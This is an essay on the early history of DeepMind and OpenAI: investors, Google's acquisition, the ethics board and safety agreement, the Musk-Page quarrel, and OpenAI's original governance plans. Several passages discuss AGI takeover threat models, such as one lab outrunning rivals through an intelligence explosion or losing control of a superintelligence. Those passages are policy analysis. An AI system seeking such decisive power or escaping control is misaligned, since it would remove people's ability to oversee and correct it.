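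Before DeepMind, Hassabis founded the games studio Elixir in 1998 and closed it in 2005, after its main project, a political simulation called *Republic: The Revolution*, came out late and much reduced in scope. Mallaby blames the failure on Hassabis, who demanded more of the technology than his engineers could deliver. Charles Matthews, who taught him the board game Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that he believed Hassabis had started Elixir simply to learn how to manage people.

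Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's youth, was the only founder who was not a scientist. He had helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and he was more interested in present-day social problems than in superintelligence. He later ran DeepMind's applied work, including its health care projects.

The founders chose London partly because they faced less competition for recruits there. Many early staff came from European universities, where Google and Facebook were not yet hiring heavily. Hassabis also gave a political reason, telling Fortune (2026) that the people who make AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S.", since it will affect the whole world. In the same interview he recalled that DeepMind had "planned for success even back in 2010", when nothing in AI was working.

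If so, the plan did not cover the company's legal form. The founders registered DeepMind Technologies Limited in September 2010 and, according to Hodson, officially launched it on 15 November. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, but a mission statement does not bind shareholders. A charity or a company limited by guarantee would have been harder to take over, but the founders needed to sell shares immediately.

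### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

British investors had little interest in AGI. When Hassabis was raising money for Elixir in the late 1990s, a London venture capitalist gave him lunch and a lot to drink, then offered him a job as a currency trader. The closest he came to finding a real investor for DeepMind before going to America was David Gammon, a financier who told Mallaby that AGI had "a deeply religious aspect" and was a search for God's algorithm.

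Hassabis therefore tried to reach Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook. Thiel helped to fund the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference for people interested in superhuman AI, organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. Legg already knew this circle, and the Substack essay *Book Review*, summarising Mallaby, says that he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them.

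In his talk at the August 2010 summit, Hassabis proposed a middle way between two older approaches to AGI. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he thought the brain worked too subtly for that. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to learning how Microsoft Excel works by examining a computer's transistors. He suggested borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as how it seems to replay experiences during sleep and draw general lessons from them. DeepMind later used a version of this idea in its game-playing programs, which learned partly by replaying stored experience.

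Thiel heard many business proposals, so Hassabis began their conversation with chess, which both had played seriously. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis told Thiel the game depended on the balance between the bishop and the knight, and that Thiel invited him to his house the next day to hear about the company. Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, argued for investing in DeepMind when most investors thought AI was a dead end, according to a summary of Mallaby's views by Shortform (2026).

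DeepMind raised about £2 million in this first round, including £1.4 million from Thiel, according to Hodson. Mallaby says Thiel put in $2 million for half the company. The amounts roughly agree, since £1.4 million was then worth a little over $2 million. If Mallaby is right about the share, the deal valued DeepMind at only about $4 million. Mallaby calls the sum "derisively small" for so large a stake, but says Hassabis had nobody else to turn to.

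Hassabis had found Thiel, DeepMind's largest early investor, through a charity that wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe. But Thiel had said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity, the period of explosive change expected after AGI, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline, so he had more reason to hurry DeepMind's research than to slow it down.

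### What safety-minded investors could get for their money

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had debated AI risk with Holden Karnofsky in 2011, also invested in DeepMind. His fund took no part in the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn himself has corrected some accounts that name him beside Thiel as an original backer. Elon Musk also invested, reportedly about $5 million. In the abstract for a talk, *From academia to industry*, Legg (2014) named Thiel and Musk among the company's well-known investors but not Tallinn.

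Musk wanted to monitor the technology, and Tallinn's stake let him stay in touch with a group whose chief scientist already took safety seriously. Neither seems to have invested mainly for profit. An investor concerned about safety could hear about progress early, introduce the founders to researchers who worked on the dangers of AI, and argue for caution before the company's habits were set.

With a 1% stake, Tallinn had hardly any formal power. He could try to persuade the founders not to sell the company, but he could not stop them. Under British company law, shareholders generally need 5% of the votes to make the directors call a meeting, and more than 25% to block a change to the company's constitution. Start-up investors also commonly agree in advance to sell if the majority accepts an offer.

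Another difficulty was that any money that bought influence over AGI research also paid for more of it. The usual defence is that the founders would have gone ahead anyway, so it was better for them to have worried investors than indifferent ones. This is a fair defence of Tallinn, who invested after DeepMind was already running, but it works less well for the people who helped the founders reach Thiel in 2010. If Mallaby is right that nobody else would have funded DeepMind, the company might not have existed without Yudkowsky's introduction.

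### Vicarious

Dileep George and Scott Phoenix founded another AGI start-up, Vicarious, in California in 2010. Like Hassabis, George wanted to take general principles from the brain, and he had earlier co-founded a company that modelled the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In October 2013 Vicarious announced a program that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from machines. George and his colleagues published the method in *Science* four years later.

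DeepMind and Vicarious shared several backers. Founders Fund invested in Vicarious, as did Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined a $40 million funding round for Vicarious in March 2014, two months after both had lost DeepMind to Google.

Vicarious took a legal precaution that DeepMind did not. Its registered name was Vicarious FPC, Inc., where FPC stands for flexible purpose corporation, a legal form that became available in California in January 2012. Vicarious was founded before then, so it must have adopted the form later. A flexible purpose corporation can pay profits to shareholders, but its founding document also includes a special purpose. Directors may put that purpose ahead of profit without breaking their duty to shareholders, and changing it generally takes a two-thirds vote of each class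 of shares. California renamed the form the social purpose corporation in 2015.

The company's name shows that it used this form, but not what special purpose it chose. A stated purpose protected the directors of Vicarious if they refused a buyer, but did not require them to refuse, so the form did not prevent a sale. Alphabet, the parent company that Google created in 2015, bought Vicarious in 2022 for a reported $100 million. Most of the business went to Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, while George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind.

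### Why DeepMind needed a larger backer

DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score better next time. In December 2013 its researchers presented a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen images and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. The program started with no knowledge of the games, and the same design worked for all of them, so the result looked like a small step toward generality.

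It was a very small step. Hodson notes that the program would fail at *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, if someone moved the bat slightly higher on the screen. DeepMind also had no product to sell. When Thiel's partners asked what it would be, Hassabis replied, in Mallaby's paraphrase, that he was working on the biggest invention in history and they were asking about products.

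Thiel stopped investing in late 2012. According to the LessWrong review, he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Most people had still never heard of deep learning, but after the ImageNet result that autumn, large companies began bidding for the same researchers as DeepMind, which had to match their salaries or lose its staff. Hassabis was soon spending half his time looking for money in California, which he hated.

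Hodson, by contrast, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, because Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Both accounts can be true if DeepMind could pay its existing staff but could not afford to grow. The games plan also depended on a business in which Hassabis had already failed once, and it would have taken up the time of people he wanted to work on AGI.

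DeepMind's later spending suggests how much money he would have needed. According to Hodson, the company spent £200 million on staff in 2017, a hundred times its first funding round, and lost £282 million that year. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could run on more than 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, whereas the Toronto team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest with two graphics chips. A small company without revenue could hardly have paid such bills in 2014. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright, as the LessWrong reviewer points out, but they did so after investors had seen from large language models what AI could do. OpenAI also relied at first on wealthy donors, whom DeepMind did not have.

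### Google, Facebook and Musk

Musk may have started the bidding by accident. He had invested in DeepMind to watch over the technology, and he distrusted Google more than any other firm. But by Mallaby's account, he boasted of the investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, which drew Google's attention to DeepMind. Page's father had been an AI researcher, and Page had once said that he built Google only to found an AI company.

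Hassabis negotiated with Google for much of 2013. To put pressure on Page, he went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house in California, where Zuckerberg said he wanted to buy DeepMind and make AI central to Facebook. Hassabis tested him by bringing up other technologies. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about augmented reality and 3D printing, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more. Hassabis turned Facebook down. It had offered more money than Google, according to the LessWrong review, but by other accounts it was unwilling to accept the oversight board DeepMind's founders wanted.

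Late in the process, Musk and Nosek tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. By Musk's later account, he called Hassabis from a closet at a party in Los Angeles to tell him that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis replied that Musk had no serious computing power. Google had more of it than almost any other company, and it could pay for DeepMind's research for years without needing a product.

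Musk's motives are unclear. He says he wanted to keep dangerous technology away from Google, but Mallaby thinks he wanted to dominate every important industry and had decided AI was one of them. Both could be true. Either way, selling to Musk would have left DeepMind with a single powerful owner, and its safety would have depended on his intentions instead of Page's. Commentators disagree about which buyer would have given DeepMind more independence, and no one has published the terms Musk had in mind.

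### What Google paid

News of the sale came out on 26 January 2014. Google never announced a price, and published figures run from $400 million to about $660 million:

| Source | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Fortune, 2019 | £400 million, converted to $486 million |
| Hodson | $600 million |
| Mallaby, speaking in 2026 | £400 million, converted to $658 million |
| The Verge, 2026 | between $400 million and $650 million |

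Some of this disagreement comes from exchange rates. Fortune (2019) converted £400 million at the 2019 rate of about $1.22 to the pound, while Mallaby used roughly the rate at the time of the sale, about $1.65. The best estimate is therefore £400 million, or around $650 million at the time. The low end of the range in The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* may come from someone mistaking pounds for dollars.

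Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000%, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million. That is roughly 18% of the sale price, much less than the half of the company that Mallaby says Thiel bought, but later investors would have diluted his share. Tallinn's 1% would have been worth about £4 million. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million.

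British commentators often regret the sale as the loss of a national champion. Mallaby disagrees, because Google went on to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London. His argument is a reasonable response to concern about jobs for British scientists, but it doesn't address the worry about which company will own the first superintelligence.

### The conditions

Besides money, the founders asked Google to agree to three conditions. DeepMind would stay in London and run its own research with access to Google's cash and computers, Google would set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of the technology, and nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis confirmed the last two conditions in interviews after the sale and said the ban also covered intelligence work. According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman pressed hardest for the board.

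In an early interview quoted by 9to5Google, Hassabis said he was setting up "an ethics board inside Google" to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. He laughed that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but added that "we are on the first rungs of the ladder." He did not make clear in the interview whether the board would advise Google's executives or have the power to overrule them.

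Google gave up little by making these promises in 2014. DeepMind had no military customers to lose, and the board would control AGI, which did not yet exist. The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, when Facebook and Musk also wanted the company. Once Google owned all the shares, DeepMind could no longer threaten to sell to someone else.

The military ban also had a gap because DeepMind published much of its research. Any army could read it, and Google's other engineers could build on the same methods without using DeepMind's software. To enforce the ban, someone would have had to decide how much of DeepMind's work a Google product could contain before the ban applied. In February 2025 Google dropped a separate, company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, according to the Substack review, Google was selling military technology to the government and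 DeepMind had no oversight committee.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson reported in 2019 that the founders had put their most important condition into a contract. A person familiar with the deal told him that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the purchase. If DeepMind ever created AGI, the agreement would give control of the core technology to a panel called the Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over alone. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel.

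This was an unusual request, because a company that buys a start-up normally owns everything the start-up invents, before or after the sale. Under the agreement as Hodson describes it, Google would keep the profits from DeepMind's ordinary work, but a group that Google did not fully control would decide what happened to the most valuable thing DeepMind might invent.

The contract has never become public, and DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about it. It said only that it had treated ethical oversight as a priority since its first days. Several important points remain unknown:

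- **When it applied.** The agreement covered AGI, a term that even specialists define differently. Suppose DeepMind built a system that could do most office work but could not run a laboratory. Google might call it a product, and Hassabis might call it AGI. Whoever had the right to settle that argument would hold much of the real power.
- **Who sat on the board, and how it voted.** Three founders could outvote two Google executives but not four. Hodson could not name the other members.
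- **Who could enforce it.** After the sale, Google owned DeepMind and could normally replace its directors, who would then be unlikely to sue Google. English law allows a contract to give rights to people who did not sign it, so the agreement could have let the founders or the Ethics Board go to court themselves. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.
- **Whether Google could change it.** Two parties to a contract can usually agree to amend or cancel it, and after 2014 one of these parties owned the other.

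Hodson's source said the agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". That may be true, but it is one anonymous person's opinion, and independent lawyers have not been able to examine the agreement.

The agreement also left Google free to reorganise anything short of AGI. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, and the hospitals that used its software had three days' notice. Hodson suggests that Hassabis's best protection was informal. Many researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, which did not want to lose them to a rival. That protection depended on people staying in their posts. Suleyman left DeepMind for another job at Google in 2019. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and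 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*).

### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk hosted a meeting of DeepMind's oversight board on 14 August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, near Los Angeles. Hassabis had invited him to join the board, partly to avoid hard feelings over the failed bid. It is unclear whether this was the same body as the Ethics Board in the contract.

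People familiar with the meeting later described it to The New York Times. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended for Google. DeepMind's founders also attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studied existential risk. Suleyman warned that AI could spread disinformation and destroy many jobs, and that the public would blame Google. He argued that the company should share its gains, for example through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought these worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated.

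The board had little chance of restraining Google. Google's three most powerful people sat on it, and they could carry on with their plans if the outsiders disagreed. The outsiders had no budget, staff or published powers. DeepMind was also years away from building the kind of system the board was meant to control, so the members had no decisions to make and discussed the future of the economy instead.

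Musk also had a conflict of interest. In May 2015, nearly three months before the meeting, Sam Altman had proposed to him that they start an AI laboratory so that someone other than Google would get to advanced AI first. So Musk was hearing DeepMind's plans while he considered backing a competitor. In December he and Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its donors. Hassabis was furious. He felt he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and that they had then, as Mallaby puts it, "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

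The dates only partly support that complaint. Musk may have learned something useful at SpaceX, but the idea of a rival laboratory came before the meeting. His chief of staff at the time, Sam Teller, later said that Musk had come away convinced that the board was worthless and that Google's leaders would accept no limit on their power. Both men have a side to defend, but they agree that the meeting destroyed what trust was left between Musk and DeepMind.

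No later meeting of this board is publicly known. In September 2016, DeepMind joined Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft in a new industry group, the Partnership on AI. Suleyman said the partnership would complement DeepMind's internal ethics board, not replace it, according to press coverage republished by the Oxford Martin School. He had recently promised that a separate panel reviewing DeepMind's health work would be unpaid and free to speak in public. DeepMind made no such promise about the board that was supposed to oversee AGI, and three years later it had still not named the board's members.

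## Why did OpenAI's founders fear Google's control of AI?

In May 2015, Sam Altman proposed a new AI laboratory to Elon Musk and wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He gave no reason, but Musk hardly needed one because he had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind more than a year earlier.

In emails, interviews and court testimony, OpenAI's founders have made four complaints about Google. They said that its leaders did not care enough whether humanity survived, that whoever built AGI first would hold decisive power, that a company run for profit would put earnings before caution, and that nobody else had the researchers and computers to compete. These complaints call for different remedies. A new chief executive could have solved the problem if it lay in the opinions of Larry Page, who ran Google. If the problem was one organisation getting too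 far ahead, a second company like Google would have helped, even one that cared just as much about profit.

Many of the emails became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. Each side picked messages that helped its case, but the founders wrote most of them while they were still allies, so the emails are generally better evidence than what the same people told a jury in 2026.

### The quarrel between Musk and Page

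Musk testified in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word, which philosophers usually spell "speciesist", means someone who favors their own species without good reason. Musk said Page had predicted an AI utopia and used the word when Musk worried about the risks.

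*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the argument, which it places at a three-day party in Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Page sat by a fire pit and argued for hours while other guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a specieist, which Musk later described as "the last straw".

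Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the quarrel to a birthday party in 2013 (Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*). In his account, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, and Musk answered, *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* (Fox Business).

How much the quarrel explains depends on when it happened. An argument in 2013 could have prompted Musk's attempt to keep DeepMind from Google, but it did not end the friendship, since in 2014 Page said publicly that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. An argument in July 2015 would have come too late to inspire OpenAI, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had replied "Agree on all" to a more detailed plan on 24 June. At most, it could have made Musk more determined. The two men may have had the same argument more than once, since Musk says he often raised AI safety late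 at night when he stayed at Page's house.

Musk is the main source, but other people heard the exchange. Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from the 2015 party. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a similar debate at a Napa Valley party, including Page's accusation. Tegmark was on good terms with Musk, who had donated to his institute, but he published his account years before Musk sued OpenAI. His book also supports the later date. Page seems never to have given his own version in public.

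Musk has also given a different reason for the end of his friendship with Page. He told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and refused to see him after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI, at a salary of $1.9 million. If so, creating OpenAI helped cause the break, though Musk now presents the break as the reason he created OpenAI.

### Did Google's leaders care about human survival?

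Musk has called Page "quite cavalier" about the danger, and says Page wanted to build a "digital god" as soon as possible. Tegmark gave a more sympathetic account, recalling that Page argued digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the universe, and that minds free to develop would almost certainly turn out well. Page worried that frightened people would delay this future or that armed forces would take over the technology.

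Part of Page's position is reasonable. If a digital mind could think and suffer as a person does, it would be hard to justify ignoring its interests just because it ran on silicon. But someone can accept this and still object to machines replacing people, because machines that win a competition for resources need not be conscious or value anything people would recognise as good. They might only be better at acquiring resources, like the paperclip maker in Nick Bostrom's example.

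There is strong evidence that Page was much less worried than Musk, but only weak evidence that he didn't care whether people died, because he seems to have expected them to merge with the machines and benefit. He and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, also played down the risks at the SpaceX meeting that August, but they were discussing jobs and public opinion, and someone can be optimistic about jobs and still be cautious about extinction.

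Page was also not the only person who determined Google's direction. Four days before that meeting, he had announced that Sundar Pichai would take over as Google's chief executive, while Page ran the new parent company, Alphabet. By around 2017, according to *Book review*, the LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Google's founders were no longer active enough to offset Pichai's more short-term outlook. The reviewer thought Pichai sounded "a bit myopic" about how far AI could go. Underestimating AGI may make a company careless with it, which is a different concern from a company wanting to create a digital god.

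### Could one laboratory take over?

Fear of concentrated power recurs throughout the early emails. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that he wanted to use AGI for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and considered the safest. In April 2016 Musk wrote to his chief of staff that the founders had created OpenAI to spread AI's power widely and keep it from "any one company or person". The New York Times had asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of his fears about AI, so he may have meant the words for publication. They are better evidence of how he wanted to present OpenAI than of what he privately believed.

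The fear depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its closest rival. If AI systems double in ability every year, on some agreed measure, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and the rival can still compete. If they double every month, as they might in an intelligence explosion, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. A laboratory with that advantage might be able to defeat its rivals' systems, or even a government, before anyone caught up.

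Mallaby doubts this would happen. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that even a system that rewrote its own code would need new data centres and more electricity before it could change the world. He said firms would also have to fit it into their work one at a time. He added that the best models of 2026 were "super close" to one another. This is evidence against the idea that the first company to pull ahead stays ahead, but it isn't conclusive, because none of these companies had yet had an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's founding may be one reason the leaders were so close.

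In 2015 and 2016 the founders could not know how fast AI would progress. Musk guessed in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success was likely to pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind had not succeeded by 2019, which is consistent with his estimate.

### The founders' picture of Hassabis

In 2013 Musk had treated Hassabis as someone to rescue from Page, but by early 2016 he feared Hassabis's own laboratory, DeepMind. He wrote in an email to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

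The phrase may distort something Hassabis did believe. He wanted the best researchers to work on AGI in one team, and he liked to compare DeepMind to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. But someone can want one careful project without wanting to rule the world with the result, and the Manhattan Project's scientists did not decide how the United States used the bomb.

Musk's other evidence was poor. According to Mallaby, Musk called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk also had a personal grievance, since Hassabis had turned down his bid for DeepMind. Mallaby thinks Musk was still bitter a year later and, if he could not build AI himself, "wanted nobody to do so".

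Sutskever and Brockman seemed to share the fear. In a September 2017 letter objecting to Musk's demand for control of OpenAI, they wrote that they, like Musk, worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever's opinion deserves some weight because he had worked with DeepMind's researchers on AlphaGo. But he and Brockman were trying to persuade Musk not to seek the same power, and agreeing with him about Hassabis strengthened their argument.

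People who worked with Hassabis describe him as unusually persuasive. Colleagues at his games studio called him the Jedi, after the *Star Wars* knights who can influence other people's minds. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's research, told Mallaby that Hassabis hated the idea of manipulating people but that his charisma made it hard to avoid. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length and concluded that his concern for safety was sincere. A biographer with that much access may grow too fond of his subject, but nothing in the released emails suggests that the OpenAI founders had evidence of a plan to dominate anyone. Their stronger argument was that even a well-meaning person could make terrible mistakes with that much power, or lose it to someone worse.

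### Would profit override caution?

Musk told a television interviewer in 2023 that he had wanted OpenAI to be "the opposite of Google", an open-source nonprofit, because the profit motive could be dangerous. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued in court that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

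The emails only partly support this version. In December 2015 Musk drafted an announcement describing OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". But less than three weeks earlier he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, and in 2017 he wanted a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports his explanation that he never opposed a for-profit arm, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern was beating Google. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but Musk's emails about DeepMind fit that description better than they fit a general objection to profit.

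The complaint can be correct even if Musk did not consistently believe it. A company that delays a new system for six months to investigate a possible danger loses six months of sales, while most of the harm from releasing it too early would fall on other people. Its directors therefore have a financial reason to release the system sooner than the public would want.

Google was a poor example of a company under pressure from impatient shareholders in 2015. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held special shares that gave them a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not remove them. Google could also afford to wait. In an email to Musk in early 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 running costs at about $250 million, not counting compute. That was a little over 1% of Alphabet's profit of roughly $20 billion. A start-up that needed revenue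 to survive would have been under more pressure. But the special shares also left two men in charge of Google, which strengthened the complaint about personal power.

Google's later conduct gives the complaint about profit more support. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes how Google sells services that include DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, despite the promise it made when it bought the laboratory. Selling to an army is very different from losing control of a superintelligence, but the promise was one of the terms of the acquisition, and Google abandoned it once it had customers who wanted the technology.

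### Did Google have all the researchers and computers?

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". In a 2023 interview, he claimed that Google and DeepMind had controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent.

No reliable count of leading researchers exists for 2015, but the available evidence suggests that Google employed a much smaller share. Of the three scientists who later shared the Turing Award for deep learning, only Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google, and only part-time. Facebook, where Yann LeCun ran the AI laboratory, could compete with Google on pay. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million a year to Wojciech Zaremba, a researcher who instead helped to found OpenAI.

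The best figures in the emails come from early 2018, when Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each, roughly matching Google's total together. Karpathy estimated that Google owned about a third of all research. That was less than half of Musk's figure, even though Karpathy had reason to emphasise Google's lead, since he was arguing that OpenAI could compete only by attaching itself to Tesla. Paper counts are a crude measure of talent, and these come from two years after OpenAI began hiring. Google was probably the largest single employer of leading researchers in 2015, but most of them worked elsewhere.

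Google's lead in compute was larger. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, the company's California laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics chips, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. By his estimate, Google had five to seven times as many as its closest known rival. DeepMind's access to Google Brain's chips was limited. It had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, and sometimes found its allowance used up when Google Brain was busy.

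The same email suggests that Google's lead in compute mattered less when the founders were planning OpenAI. Sutskever explained that until very recently nobody had been able to combine many chips to run a single experiment faster. Google could run more experiments than a university, but each one took about as long, so in his view academics had the same "effective compute" as industry. That changed in 2017, when Facebook trained a large image-recognition network on 256 chips with almost no loss of efficiency. The complaint about compute was therefore only partly true in 2015 and much more accurate two years later.

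Musk certainly believed that OpenAI was far behind. On launch day he told the new staff that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". He was right that a new laboratory with a handful of researchers could not match Google, but Facebook and others already provided some of the counterbalance that he told the jury did not exist. Musk had little reason to trust Facebook more than Google, and he would have needed to explain why these companies did not make Google safer.

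### One project or several?

Hassabis thought that founding OpenAI made AI more dangerous. He wanted one leading project because a laboratory that is well ahead can stop to investigate a problem. With a year's lead, it can spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. If four laboratories are equally advanced, any that stops for a month falls a month behind the others.

More projects also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI in a way that ruins the world, and that the risks are independent. With four projects, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If competition makes the laboratories more careless and raises each project's risk to 15%, the total rises to about 48%.

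OpenAI's founders also considered what people might do with AI that worked as intended. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Suppose the owners of a single successful project have a 30% chance of disastrously abusing their power, and that having several projects removes this risk completely. The single project's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, which is slightly higher than the 34% for four careful projects but lower than the 48% for four careless ones.

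Someone who mainly fears a dictator has reason to want more AI projects, while someone who mainly fears that nobody can control a superintelligence has reason to want fewer, because a rival's machine offers little protection if it has the same fault. OpenAI's founders feared both dangers, but their plan dealt better with the danger of a dictator.

Later events support Hassabis's concern about racing. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022. OpenAI's founders had created it as a safer alternative to Google, but it then rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic, a company with a similar purpose, was about to launch a comparable product. A few months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime."

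But nobody knows whether there would have been only one project without OpenAI. Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were already hiring deep-learning researchers, and any of them might have started to pursue AGI once it looked profitable. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though the reviewer was not convinced. OpenAI may have started the race earlier or made it more intense, but there would probably have been several serious AI projects without it.

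The plan for one project also required people to trust whoever owned it, and even DeepMind's founders did not fully trust Google. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, because he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. When he decided he had to sell, he and Mustafa Suleyman insisted on an independent board to oversee AGI, and after the sale they spent years trying to loosen Google's control.

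Despite their rivalry, both groups of founders thought that an ordinary company should not have the final say over AGI. Hassabis and Suleyman tried to restrain Google from inside, where they could use its money and computers, while Musk and Altman tried to build a competitor.

Musk's co-founders at OpenAI soon worried about his control of AI, as he had worried about Page's and Hassabis's. Altman testified in May 2026 that they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". According to Fortune (2026), he recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of the laboratory when he died, and Musk replying that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman gave this account while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but Sutskever and Brockman had put the same worry about lasting control in writing in 2017.

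## How was OpenAI designed in 2015, and what was each part meant to prevent?

Sam Altman's first detailed plan for OpenAI gave five people joint control of AGI, so that nobody could own it alone. Over the following months he added a safety board and a rule about dangerous releases, while Elon Musk questioned whether the laboratory should be a charity. The charity they registered in December 2015 had no shareholders and could not pay out profits. Its legal documents included almost none of the safety checks in the drafts.

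The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises several of these drafts, which became trial exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

### Five governors and a foundation

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He also promised to obey all regulation and support it aggressively. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

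Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View, California, and try to create the first general AI. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five governors would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as governors.

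Foundation ownership addressed the danger that a company would control AGI. Google could buy DeepMind because DeepMind had shares to sell, and a foundation has none. Having five governors addressed the danger that one person would control AGI. Altman also thought whoever ran the team probably should not sit on the governing board. He gave no reason, but the head of a laboratory is under pressure to produce results, and a board that includes the head has to judge that person's work in their presence.

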